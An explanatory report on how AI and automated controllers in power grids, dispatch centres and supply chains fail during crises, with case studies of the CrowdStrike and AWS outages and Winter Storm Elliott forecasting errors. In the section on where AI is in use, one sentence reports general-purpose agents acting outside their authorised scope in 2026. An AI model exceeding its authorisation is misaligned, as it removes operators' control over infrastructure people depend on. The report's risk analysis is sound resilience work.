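# When AI that runs critical infrastructure fails during another crisis: cascading risk and the design of fallbacks

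## How automated control of infrastructure works and how failures cascade

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems a society cannot do without, including electricity, water, communications, transport and emergency services. Automatic equipment has controlled parts of these systems for generations, but machine learning is a recent addition. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes models that forecast electricity demand and models that predict storm damage so that utilities can place repair crews before the storm arrives.

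Suppose a storm worse than any on record brings down lines, blocks roads and leaves a fifth of a region's customers without power. The demand forecasting model, trained on years of ordinary days, still counts those customers, so the control room schedules generation for demand that no longer exists. The software that assigns repair crews treats missing readings from dead smart meters as an absence of faults and sends crews to the wrong district. On a quiet day, someone would notice either error and correct it with little harm. During the storm, the same errors lengthen the outage because the grid has few spare lines and the staff are stretched thin. How do such failures come to coincide, how far does the harm spread, and what should be ready to take over?

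The crew-assignment software is an AI controller, meaning a system, usually containing a learned model, whose output changes how infrastructure runs, either directly or through an operator who accepts it. Engineers call it decision support when the software informs or recommends and a person decides, and closed-loop control when the system measures, decides and acts without waiting for a person. The distinction can blur in practice, because a dispatcher who accepts every recommendation for lack of time to check it is effectively part of a closed loop.

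### The layers of a power grid

Transmission lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current (60 hertz, or cycles per second, in North America) falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when consumption is lower. Control loops that run at very different speeds keep generation and consumption in balance. The fast loops act on local measurements, while the slow ones cover the whole system. Dagle and Schoenwald (2021), in *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*, explain that the work is divided this way because long-distance communication links are too slow and too unreliable for a control centre to handle the fastest tasks.

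Protection relays form the fastest layer. A relay detects a fault, such as a short circuit, and signals a circuit breaker to open. Most modern relays do this in about 5 milliseconds, and some in as little as 2. Relays follow fixed settings and generally measure only their own part of the grid. A relay may therefore disconnect an overloaded line, as its settings require, even when losing that line overloads the next one.

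Frequency control works over the following seconds. A governor on each participating generator raises output as frequency falls, in a fixed proportion called droop. At a common setting of 5 percent, a 5 percent fall in frequency would raise output by the generator's full rated capacity, so a fall of 0.1 hertz on a 60-hertz grid (about 0.17 percent) raises it by about 3.3 percent of that capacity. All the governors respond to the same grid frequency, so the plants share the work of offsetting a sudden loss of generation without exchanging messages. Automatic generation control then corrects the remaining error. About every four seconds, it gathers the frequency error and the flows between neighbouring control areas and adjusts the set-points (target outputs) of selected plants. If frequency keeps falling, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. In North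 America this starts before the frequency reaches 59 hertz, early enough to keep power plants' under-speed protection from disconnecting them.

People take part in grid control on the scale of minutes. Operators use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to monitor and switch remote equipment. Energy management software uses SCADA measurements to look for cheaper or safer ways to run the grid and to check the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. Dagle and Schoenwald describe these control-centre schemes as generally slow and open-loop, with humans involved.

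The slowest operating layer handles forecasting and scheduling. *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) puts economic dispatch (how much each running plant should produce) on a scale of hours, unit commitment (which plants to start) days ahead, and outage management at hours to days. These decisions rely on demand and weather forecasts. Much of what CSIS lists as AI for grid reliability belongs to this layer.

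Xie and colleagues explain that designers of a slower control loop have traditionally assumed that the faster loops will already have settled. The structure depends on this assumption, which confines errors on a normal day. If the forecast misses demand by 1 percent, governors and automatic generation control draw on reserve power, and nobody outside the control room notices. But when the forecast is badly wrong and the grid is damaged, too few plants are running, the reserves that the fast loops rely on are gone, and relays cannot speed up a power station that takes hours to start. The forecasting error then shows up long after operators could easily have corrected it, when load shedding may be the only remedy fast enough.

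### Supply chains and dispatch centres

Other infrastructure has similar layers, though with fewer fast-acting controls. Industrial engineers often use the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from sensors and actuators (level 0) through local controllers and supervisory systems to business networks (levels 4 and 5). It fits a warehouse or a water plant as well as a substation. The table gives rough equivalents.

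| Time scale | Power grid | Supply chain | Emergency dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Relays, governors, automatic generation control | Conveyor stops, cold-store temperature control | Call routing, caller location |
| Minutes | SCADA and energy management software | Warehouse software that assigns picking and loading | Software that recommends which vehicle to send |
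| Hours to days | Demand forecasts, plant scheduling, repair crews | Sales forecasts, reordering, delivery routes | Call-volume forecasts, shifts, ambulance positions |

If a grid loses its central software, its machines still respond to frequency through physics and simple local controls such as governors. Dispatch centres and supply chains, in the two right-hand columns, have no equivalent of a governor. If a dispatch centre loses its software, its staff have to work with radios, maps and paper while calls keep arriving at the same rate. A supply chain can draw on its stocks, which last in proportion to their size and are smallest where planning software has cut them most.

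### Fixed logic, optimisation, learned models and agents

"Automation" covers several kinds of software that fail in different ways. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, separates logic-based automation and traditional statistical models from machine learning, large language models and AI agents. Treating optimisation software as a separate category also helps when studying failures.

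Fixed logic follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as opening a breaker if the current exceeds a set value for a set time. Anyone can read and test the rule, and the same input gives the same output. It fails in situations the engineer did not foresee. Foreseeing them can be hard, especially for remedial action schemes, which protect a grid over long distances. On the transmission corridor between the Pacific Northwest and California, such a scheme responds to the loss of a line by cutting hydroelectric output in the north and switching off water pumps in the south, before the diverted power overloads lines elsewhere. Operators arm it in advance for particular contingencies. Dagle and Schoenwald note that this requires engineers to work through a huge set of scenarios, and that their studies can hardly account for every uncertainty.

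Optimisation software searches for the best plan within stated limits. In outline, software that schedules power plants minimises the total cost of generation while matching generation to forecast demand and keeping every line within its limit. If the demand figure is wrong or the map of the network is outdated, the plan will be optimal for those inputs but may not suit the real grid. When the grid is badly damaged, there may be no plan that satisfies every limit, and the outcome then depends on how the designers programmed the software to handle that case.

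Developers fit a learned model to data instead of writing a rule for each case, and the model reproduces the patterns in that data. This lets it forecast demand from weather, holidays and habits better than a hand-written formula, but also exposes it to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it now meets. In unfamiliar conditions, an ordinary forecasting model still returns a number in the usual format, and nothing marks it as unreliable unless someone has added a check. CISA adds that because it is difficult to see how a model reached its output, errors can be harder to diagnose and recovery can be slower.

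General-purpose AI agents, many of them built on large language models, can interpret instructions, choose among tools and take a series of actions. Developers usually build some randomness into the language model, so the same request may produce different responses. This randomness and the wide range of possible actions make agents harder to test. CISA places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model, close to the equipment, and language models typically at the business levels. An agent that writes work orders can still affect the physical system through the crews who carry them out.

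Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* that moving from rules to learned patterns changes the nature of the risk. He suggests that a grid model facing an unprecedented heat wave might calculate that cutting off a region is "optimal" and so set off a cascade. This is a hypothetical example from an opinion column, and it assumes more autonomy than most grid operators give AI. In an International Energy Agency survey that CSIS cites, 23 percent of grid operators had AI in daily operations, and operators preferred to keep it advisory. Bailey's narrower point, that good performance in routine conditions can hide brittleness in rare ones, does not depend on the example.

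Real installations mix these kinds. A learned forecast may feed an optimiser, which sends its schedule to controllers that run on fixed logic. An error in the forecast can then pass through an orderly schedule to the controllers, even if every downstream part works perfectly. Most recorded failures involve fixed logic or conventional software, so they are good evidence of how a loss of control spreads and how staff cope with it, but not of how often a learned model will err.

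### The terms of failure

In a cascading failure, each failure raises the load or stress on other parts and causes further failures. For example, when a power line trips, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, and one of those can overload and trip in turn. Cascades also spread from one sector to another. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how, during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, problems in gas production spread to power stations and from there to the water supply.

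A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly separate parts, as when a flood reaches the basement that houses both the main control server and its backup. It can look like a cascade from outside, but while spare capacity may stop a cascade, a backup server doesn't help if the same flood reaches it. Two AI models trained on the same data can fail together in a similar way, even if they run in different cities.

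Two infrastructures are interdependent when each needs the other. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, by Lewis and Petit, treats this as two one-way dependencies. For example, a water utility's pumps may need power from a substation, while a power station on the same grid needs the utility's water for cooling. The paper uses four classes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). Physical links carry goods such as water or power, and cyber links carry data. Geographic links exist because assets are close together, and logical links run through human decisions, mostly about money and staff. An AI controller mainly adds cyber links, some of which are easy to overlook because they are indirect. A control room restoring a grid may depend on a forecast from a data centre that needs power from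 the same grid.

A fallback takes over when the AI controller is lost or no longer trusted. Grids already have one for the loss of central frequency control. Dagle and Schoenwald write that if all communications for this control failed, plants would continue at their last assigned set-points and their governors would share any change in load. The grid could keep running this way, but the risk would grow the longer communications stayed down.

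A safe state is a condition the system can hold without causing harm. Standing still is usually a safe state for a conveyor belt, but not for an ambulance service, because people who need an ambulance come to harm while they wait. Holding the last set-points is acceptable until demand has moved too far from its level when the links failed.

People often use reliability, robustness and resilience interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. Reliability is steady delivery of the service, which for a grid means supplying the power users need at a voltage and frequency within tolerance. Robustness is the capacity to keep performing when conditions depart from those the designers expected. Resilience, in the US Department of Homeland Security definition that Lewis and Petit quote, is the "ability to resist, absorb, recover from or successfully adapt to adversity". A demand forecast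 that is accurate on 360 days of the year and useless on the other five looks reliable on average but is not robust. The grid that uses it may still be resilient, provided someone detects the bad days and has another way to schedule the power plants.

### When the crisis and the failure share a cause

This risk differs from ordinary software failures and storm damage to grids because the crisis makes the AI more likely to fail, and that failure makes the crisis worse.

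An average failure rate does not show how often failures coincide with crises. If a controller fails in 0.1 percent of hours, and its region is in crisis for 1 percent of hours, the two would overlap for about five minutes a year if they were independent. If half of the controller's failures fell within crises, the overlap would be more than four hours a year, and the supplier could still truthfully advertise 99.9 percent availability. There is reason to expect such clustering. A storm can cut the power and communications that the software needs, and it also brings a surge of work and conditions that are rare in the training data. Yet these are the hours when operators want the software's help. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, recommends machine-learning decision support because it can speed up operators' decisions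 "during critical moments".

The second condition depends on the software's decisions. A wrong schedule uses up reserves, and a wrong crew assignment delays a repair. CISA also warns of false alarms, which distract operators and can lead to further human error. Any of these can prolong the outage. A longer outage drains the backup batteries at telephone masts and sensors, which leaves the software with still less data, so the two conditions reinforce each other.

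Many failures meet only one of the conditions. A billing model that breaks down because of a hurricane meets the first, but billing can wait until the storm is over. A relay with a random manufacturing defect meets the second, since it may open a line during the storm, but the storm did not cause the defect. A crew-assignment model that needs live meter data meets both, because a storm can cut off that data when crews are needed for repairs.

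Deliberate attack is a different problem because an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose the moment and adapt to the defence. It is relevant here when the attack is itself the crisis or when the same fallback must also handle attacks. The electricity use of AI data centres is also a separate subject, relevant here only when it strains the grid during an emergency or when a data centre that runs a controller loses power.

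## Listing what the AI decides and what it needs to keep working

Whoever is responsible for an AI controller has to list the decisions it makes before designing a fallback, because a fallback takes over particular decisions. Each entry in the list states the decision, the people or equipment that act on it, how long they have to act, and what happens if the output is wrong, late or missing.

*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory for electric utilities, includes questions about the same three failures, which it calls inaccuracy, latency and unavailability. Each needs its own answer, partly because staff notice them at different speeds. If the crew-assignment tool goes blank during a storm, dispatchers know within a minute and pick up the radio. If it slows down, crews finish their jobs and sit idle while the dispatcher waits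 for the screen to refresh. If it is wrong, a crew may drive for an hour to a street that still has power, and the dispatcher learns of the mistake only when the crew calls in. Staff can also mistake a missing output for a good one. When a forecasting program stops updating, the display may keep showing its last forecast, and without a time stamp nobody can tell that the forecast is six hours old.

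Some regulators have begun to demand such lists. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first report due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The commission was responding to what Walton describes as a new risk to critical infrastructure (*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned for a similar review, seeking details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The attorney general said he knew that utilities were using AI, but that the public had no way to see how much or where.

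An internal inventory is probably most likely to miss AI in vendor software. A utility may buy a scheduling package as ordinary software, and the supplier may add a learned model in a later update without anyone changing the purchase record. Asking each department whether it uses AI will miss this. It is more reliable to trace each schedule, alarm and recommendation that reaches the control room back to the software that produced it.

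The inventory may also have to cover the AI that neighbouring operators use. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gradually increased the number of grid operators with AI. The whole grid's performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected actions of those with it. This result comes from a working paper about a simulated grid, so it cannot show how real operators would behave, but it is a reason to ask neighbouring operators what their software is allowed to do.

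### Where AI is in use

Grid operators have deployed AI mostly to forecast, inspect or sort information. ERCOT uses two machine-learning tools, one to predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and the other to predict the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast two hours, one day and one week ahead and update every hour. They average the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff read the results in a web-based analysis tool, so the forecasting tools do not control the grid directly.

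ERCOT was also developing a tool in August 2025 to find the causes of odd market prices. Most of these prices came from wrong data entering the optimisation software that dispatches power plants, and the existing rule-based checks could miss some of them for more than six months. The dispatch software is conventional, but the example shows how long a wrong input can last when the output still looks plausible.

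PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications from power plants that want to connect. HyperQ checks, for instance, whether an applicant has proved its right to use the land (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, adds that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

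Several of PJM's earlier experiments never reached daily use. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that a learned model forecast some power exchanges with neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but PJM ended the project because nobody had time to maintain it. PJM also dropped a model that could show disturbances in demand as a storm crossed the region, because the display gave operators no guidance on what to do. Both models worked technically, so an announcement that a model works is not enough to show that it will be used in daily operations.

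The use of AI in contingency analysis is mostly at an earlier stage. In this analysis, software simulates the loss of one component at a time to check the N-1 rule. ERCOT has to limit how many of these simulations it runs in real time because the calculations are slow. It lists machine learning only as a possible way to speed up the related optimisation.

Jones and colleagues sort uses across the industry into "Ready Now", "Emerging" and "Future State", based on their judgement of maturity rather than a count of installations. "Ready Now" includes demand and weather forecasting, wildfire detection and the coordination of small generators and batteries. "Emerging", which covers pilots and early deployments, includes locating faults on lines and dispatching repair crews in real time. The best available count is still the International Energy Agency's survey of grid operators.

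Language models have a much less direct role in running the grid. PJM tested a chatbot that searches its manuals and found it imperfect but promising. ERCOT suggests that language models could one day interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and recommend load shedding, but lists this only as a potential use. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses AI agents to prepare data and run simulations for connection studies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which supplies the agents, claims that they cut about two weeks of data preparation to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions, and delaying a planning study by a day during a storm would not harm anyone.

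Agents and assistants for real-time operation are still at the research stage. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy gave the Electric Power Research Institute an award for an agent project on local distribution grids, one of 278 awards that POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* covers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing AI to help control-room staff decide where to send electricity and which parts of the grid to isolate. That work is being done in a control-room simulator, according to AZoM's *PNNL Launches AI Initiative to Strengthen National Power Grid Security*. General-purpose agents acted outside their authorised scope several times in 2026, which is a reason to record what an agent's login permits as well as what it is instructed to do.

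Less information is available on water, logistics and emergency dispatch. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that the Connecticut request extends to gas and water, including whether AI helps to manage those systems at all. Haulage firms and warehouses do not report to a utility commission, so a hospital that relies on them has to ask them directly.

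### When advice becomes control

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's large grids, distinguishes three modes of AI use: decision support, active control, and a co-pilot mode between them. In co-pilot mode, the AI works alongside the operator and prepares actions for approval. Active control is a form of closed-loop control.

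The mode described in the manual may not be the one in use during a storm. Suppose a crew-dispatch tool produces 600 assignments an hour for four dispatchers to approve. Each dispatcher receives 150 an hour, or one every 24 seconds. If a proper check of the map, the crew's skills and the latest calls takes two minutes, a dispatcher can check only 30 of them. The other 120 must wait, which delays repairs, or be approved unchecked. Most people would approve them, especially if the tool has been right all year and they pay less attention out of habit. The software is then in active control of four assignments in five, although nobody changed a setting.

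An inventory should record how many recommendations arrive in the busiest hour, how long it takes to check one properly, and how often staff changed the output in the last emergency. If staff changed few recommendations, the advice may have been good, or they may not have checked it properly. In emergency dispatch, comparing the accepted recommendations with what crews found on arrival would show how many errors dispatchers missed.

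PJM's work on load shedding shows why "a person will verify it" needs more detail. In 2022, during a derecho (a fast-moving line of severe thunderstorms), PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers to prevent a cascade. Sixteen transmission outages had already happened. Operators had to consider ten possible further failures and several limits at once, but PJM's tools were designed for one failure and one limit at a time.

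Researchers later proposed an optimisation method to find how much demand to cut, and a machine-learning algorithm that suggests alternative distribution lines to disconnect. Walter and colleagues write that tests succeeded, but that an operator would still have to verify each plan if PJM adopted the method. An operator could do this fairly quickly by running the plan through a power-flow simulation and looking for lines that stay overloaded. This would show whether the plan relieves the grid, but not whether a smaller cut would have been enough or whether one of the chosen lines feeds a hospital, so the procedure has to list everything the operator must check.

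### Sorting decisions by consequence

An organisation with forty entries in its inventory cannot give them all the same attention. The Cognito workbook sorts AI uses into four levels by what happens when they fail.

- **Low:** work becomes less efficient. Predictive maintenance is here, because engineers review its suggestions over weeks or months.
- **Moderate:** the failure needs a significant response but seldom threatens safety directly. Jones and colleagues put demand forecasting and crew dispatch at this level.
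- **High:** outages last longer, equipment suffers or people may be in danger. Fault location and wildfire detection belong here.
- **Highest:** safety and reliability are at immediate risk, possibly through cascading failure.

Many of these ratings depend on staff having time for review. Crew dispatch is Moderate because dispatchers can override the software, and forecasting is Moderate because staff have several chances to correct a day-ahead forecast. Both reasons hold on an ordinary day. But with 24 seconds per assignment, dispatchers largely lose the chance to override the software, and the longer outages that follow match the workbook's description of High. It makes sense to rate each use twice, once for a normal day and once for the worst day the organisation still expects to use it.

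Users of the workbook also rate the possible harm from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories, such as loss of service, safety and damage to assets, and add up the scores. A total of 0 to 15 counts as low risk, 16 to 30 as medium and 31 to 45 as high. Adding the scores can hide a severe harm. A tool that scores 5 for service loss, safety and asset damage, and 0 for everything else, totals 15 and is rated low risk. Real failures usually cause some harm in the other six categories too, but the overall rating could still be much lower than the worst harm warrants. A simple remedy is to rate a tool as high risk if it scores 5 in any category, whatever its total.

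### Tracing what the tool depends on

The second half of the inventory lists what each system needs in order to run. The four classes of Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly are useful because each prompts a different search.

Physical dependencies are the easiest to find. Servers, screens and telephone masts need electricity, and their generators need fuel deliveries. Cyber dependencies take longer to trace and include the telephone network, the cloud services that host the software, feeds of weather and meter data, and updates from vendors. Satellite timing is another cyber dependency, since many mobile networks and grid sensors set their clocks by navigation satellites. If the signal disappears, a receiver relies on its internal clock, which drifts out of step after hours or days depending on its quality.

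Geographic dependencies can be found on a map. Telephone cables may hang from the same poles as the power lines, so a falling tree can cut both. Logical dependencies involve people and contracts. The only engineer who can restart the dispatch tool may work from home in the district that has lost power, or the supplier's contract may only require a reply on the next working day.

A new model can also make an old data source more important than its owners realise. For example, a crew-dispatch tool may come to rely on smart-meter data that a utility first collected for billing. ERCOT warns that data may need better security and redundancy once operators rely on it for critical decisions. It also notes that NERC's security standards limit its use of cloud computing. The software most directly involved in running the grid may therefore depend less on the cloud than a crew-scheduling tool, which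 utilities often buy as an ordinary business application.

### Two shared dependencies that failed

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on Windows computers. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the update contained a rule that used 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory outside its allotted area and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation software had missed the mismatch, and the company released this type of update to everyone at once instead of starting with a small group.

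CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected computers could not download the correction because they kept crashing on startup. Staff had to start those machines in recovery mode and delete a file, and for encrypted machines they first had to enter a recovery key. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. In Alaska, state troopers warned that many 911 call centres were not working correctly.

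The fault was in fixed logic, so the case is relevant to backups rather than to learned models. If a dispatch centre's main and standby computers both ran Falcon, they could fail within minutes of each other, and a second building with the same software would be no safer.

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 also began in conventional automation, and redundant parts contributed to the failure. Amazon traced the outage to DynamoDB, a database in its Northern Virginia region that many other AWS services use. Other programs find the database through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One Amazon program writes plans for the directory entry, and several independent copies of a second program apply them, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

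That night one copy was running unusually slowly. While it was still applying an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with the old one, and the clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use. This left the directory entry with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it. Programs could not find the database from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until engineers restored the entry at 2:25 a.m.

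The failure continued to spread after the repair. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers relied on DynamoDB, and when the database returned, that system had such a backlog that it stopped making progress. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the original fault was fixed. A backup that started new servers in the same region only when trouble began would have had the same problem, while one that was already running had a better chance of working, provided it did not need the database.

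Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but legitimate customers still could not get in. The site relied on a component that looks up account details. Engineers had arranged to bypass that component if it did not respond, but it responded with invalid data, which they had not prepared for.

### A storm-crew dispatch tool, dependency by dependency

The table describes an imaginary utility whose dispatch tool runs in the cloud and sends jobs to tablets in the repair trucks. It compares a backup copy of the tool in another cloud region with a backup that uses printed maps and the utility's own voice radio. The durations are assumptions, and a real utility would replace them with measured ones.

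| What the tool needs | Class | How long it lasts without mains power | Does a second cloud copy share it? | Do paper and radio share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power in the dispatch room | Physical | 48 hours on the building's generator | Yes | Yes, for lights and the radio console |
| Mobile network to the tablets | Cyber | 4 hours on mast batteries | Yes | No |
| Internet link to the dispatch room | Cyber | 8 hours on the carrier's batteries | Yes | No |
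| Main cloud region | Cyber | Several days on generators, though a software fault can stop it at once | No, unless both copies use the same sign-in or database | No |
| Smart-meter outage reports | Cyber | Under a minute, enough for a last message | Yes | No, dispatchers use customers' calls and SCADA |
| Satellite positions of trucks | Cyber | As long as the truck can power its receiver | Yes | No, crews report by voice |
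| Security software on dispatch computers | Cyber | As long as the computers run, but a bad update can stop them at any time | Yes | Only if the radio console runs on the same computers |
| Supplier's engineer, working from home | Logical | 3 hours on a laptop battery | Yes | No |
| Fuel for the trucks | Physical | One 12-hour shift, because filling-station pumps stop | Yes | Yes |

If the power fails across the whole district at 6 p.m., the meters send their last messages within a minute, so the tool receives little information about faults that develop later. The engineer's laptop runs out of power at 9 p.m. At 10 p.m. the masts go down and the tablets stop receiving jobs, although the dispatch room has 44 hours of power left and the cloud region is unaffected. The tool can run only until the first component it cannot work without fails, which here is after four hours, and a second cloud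 copy would not extend that time.

Crews can keep working past 10 p.m. with paper and radio if the utility's radio towers have their own generators, which need a row in the backup's table. The next limit comes at 6 a.m., when the trucks run out of fuel. For this utility, a fuel tank with a hand pump at the depot would help storm repairs more than a second cloud contract. The table also shows that the utility and the masts depend on each other, since the masts need its electricity and its crews need the masts. If the tool's repair priorities include the lines that feed those masts, repairing them early can keep the tool working through the night.

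## Why grid forecasts and controllers fail in extreme conditions

The hypothetical dispatch tool stops responding when the masts around it run out of power. Forecasting models and learned controllers can also fail with their power and data links intact, when the weather or customers' behaviour is unlike anything in their training data.

### How a forecast is made

Short-term demand forecasts start with weather forecasts. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), three vendors send PJM hourly weather forecasts for 28 stations, beginning six days ahead. PJM averages them, giving more weight to vendors with better records. Several models, each trained on three years of data, use this average to predict demand, and PJM combines their predictions in a second weighted average. The models run again every hour as new readings arrive. For the next day's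 forecast, support staff correct for each model's known biases and agree on the final figure with the dispatchers.

Grid operators use different kinds of forecasting models. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large federal utility, prepared for the winter of 2022 with 24 traditional statistical models (regressions) trained on three years of data. Their inputs were the calendar, the temperature in the region's five largest cities and a weighted average of the last 72 hours' temperatures, since buildings take time to cool. Another grid operator told S&P Global (2023) that it uses neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and that human forecasters make the final forecast. Both kinds of model are fitted to past data. A failure of one is therefore relevant to the other, but doesn't show which would do worse.

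Wind forecasts similarly use a curve to convert predicted wind speed into power output. Output climbs steeply with wind speed, levels off at the turbine's rated power and drops to zero at around 25 metres per second, when a typical turbine shuts down to prevent damage. Near that limit, an error of one or two metres per second can lead to a forecast of full output when there is none, or the reverse.

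### Why rare weather produces large errors

Three years of data include only three Christmases and perhaps a handful of severe cold spells. Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to most of the eastern United States on the Christmas weekend of 2022. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), NERC and regional bodies, found that many operators' models lacked data from comparable days. For one operator, the cold was three standard deviations below its normal December lows. A longer history would have been of limited help. Slides by Fitzpatrick (2023) list the storm's temperature drop as the most drastic in PJM's operating records, which go back to 2014.

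When a temperature lies outside the training data, the forecast depends on the form of the model. Suppose the coldest training day was 15°F (−9°C), with demand of 120 gigawatts, and the real temperature falls to 0°F. A simple decision tree returns an average of training examples, so its forecast stays near 120 gigawatts. A straight-line regression that adds one gigawatt for each degree the temperature drops forecasts 135. Real demand may be higher than either forecast, because heat pumps lose capacity in severe cold and homes switch to electric resistance heating. According to FERC and NERC, the hourly demand of such homes can be up to four times as high at −10°F as at 32°F, a point they had already made after the 2021 Texas crisis.

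The speed of the temperature drop also mattered. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the temperature fell from 49°F to 7°F. On a normal winter day, heaters switch on and off at different times, so only some draw power at once, but during the sudden cold they ran continuously.

Most operators also expected the holiday to lower demand, as it normally does when offices close, but the cold outweighed this effect. Some operators later reran their forecasts with the actual temperatures and the results were still wrong, so better weather forecasts alone would not have solved the problem. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central states, told S&P Global that its models may also have lowered their demand forecasts to account for snow and ice that never came.

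Missing or wrong data can add to the error. A model that starts from the latest demand reading may forecast low demand for a district that has lost power, although its heaters will all start together when power returns. Operators can also misjudge demand. During Elliott, PJM paid some customers to use less electricity and first estimated the reduction at 7,400 megawatts (MW), but later found that it was about 3,500 MW.

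Forecasting software may print a confidence interval beside its forecast, but the interval is often calculated from past errors and so describes only ordinary days. If those errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, demand would fall within 3 percent of the forecast on about 95 percent of days and exceed it by 9 percent or more about once in a billion days. Yet the eight operators that FERC and NERC studied missed the peaks of Elliott's two worst days by an average of 9.88 percent.

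### From a forecast error to a shortage

Operators schedule enough plants to meet forecast demand, plus a reserve. Suppose a small grid expects demand of 10,000 MW and schedules 11,000 MW of generation. The table shows what happens when demand exceeds the forecast, plants fail, or both.

| What goes wrong | Demand (MW) | Available generation (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 3 percent above forecast, 2 percent of generation fails | 10,300 | 10,780 | 480 MW spare |
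| Demand 10 percent above forecast, no failures | 11,000 | 11,000 | Nothing spare |
| Demand as forecast, 6 percent of generation fails | 10,000 | 10,340 | 340 MW spare |
| Demand 10 percent above forecast, 6 percent of generation fails | 11,000 | 10,340 | 660 MW short |

The reserve covers either of the larger errors alone but not the two together, and severe cold causes both. If imports and quick-starting plants cannot supply the missing 660 MW, the operator has to disconnect customers.

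The time left to respond to a forecast error matters as much as its size. On the evening of 23 December 2022, PJM had about 3,000 MW of plants that it could no longer start in time for the peak. It could have recalled another 1,692 MW from maintenance, but only with 72 hours' notice. With a correct forecast three days earlier, PJM might have been able to use both.

A low forecast can also leave power plants short of fuel. FERC and NERC found that the owners of many gas-fired plants had not arranged gas before operators called on the plants, and by then none was available. If the forecast suggests a plant won't be needed, its owner has less reason to buy gas in advance, and the plant may be useless as a reserve when the error is discovered.

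### Winter Storm Elliott, hour by hour

PJM's initial forecast of peak demand for 23 December, made days ahead, was 14 percent too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. By 22 December the forecast was 124,600 MW, and forecasters and dispatchers raised it to 127,000 MW that day. Demand reached 136,010 MW, about 9,000 MW above the final forecast.

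Hourly updates corrected the error slowly. Conference slides by Sotkiewicz show that at 11:45 a.m. PJM's forecast for 6 p.m. was 7.87 percent too low. At 5:45 p.m., it was still 4.25 percent, or nearly 5,800 MW, too low.

Human judgement didn't correct the forecast either. PJM had tended to overestimate holiday demand in earlier years and had changed its process to correct for this. While staff prepared the forecast for 24 December, demand on the 23rd was running below the forecast made the day before. They attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to last into the next day. That inference was reasonable given past holidays, but demand then rose through the afternoon as the cold arrived.

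Other operators also underestimated demand. FERC and NERC compared 64 forecasts of peak demand with actual demand. Eight operators had made the forecasts one to four days ahead, and only eight forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25 percent for 23 December and 8.51 percent for the 24th, while many operators normally aim for about 3 percent. The two utilities that had added a margin for forecast error, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and LG&E/KU in Kentucky, had the lowest errors for the 24th. Two cases are weak evidence that a margin helps, but adding one is easy and requires no new model.

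Plant failures did more damage than forecast errors. Across the eastern grid, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst moment. PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity, some 31,000 MW more than its forecast peak. Between 5 a.m. and 6 p.m., outages rose by about 19,600 MW, roughly twice the forecast error. PJM had little or no warning in 92 percent of cases where a generator failed to perform. The scheduling software relied on plant owners' reports, so it counted generation that was unavailable.

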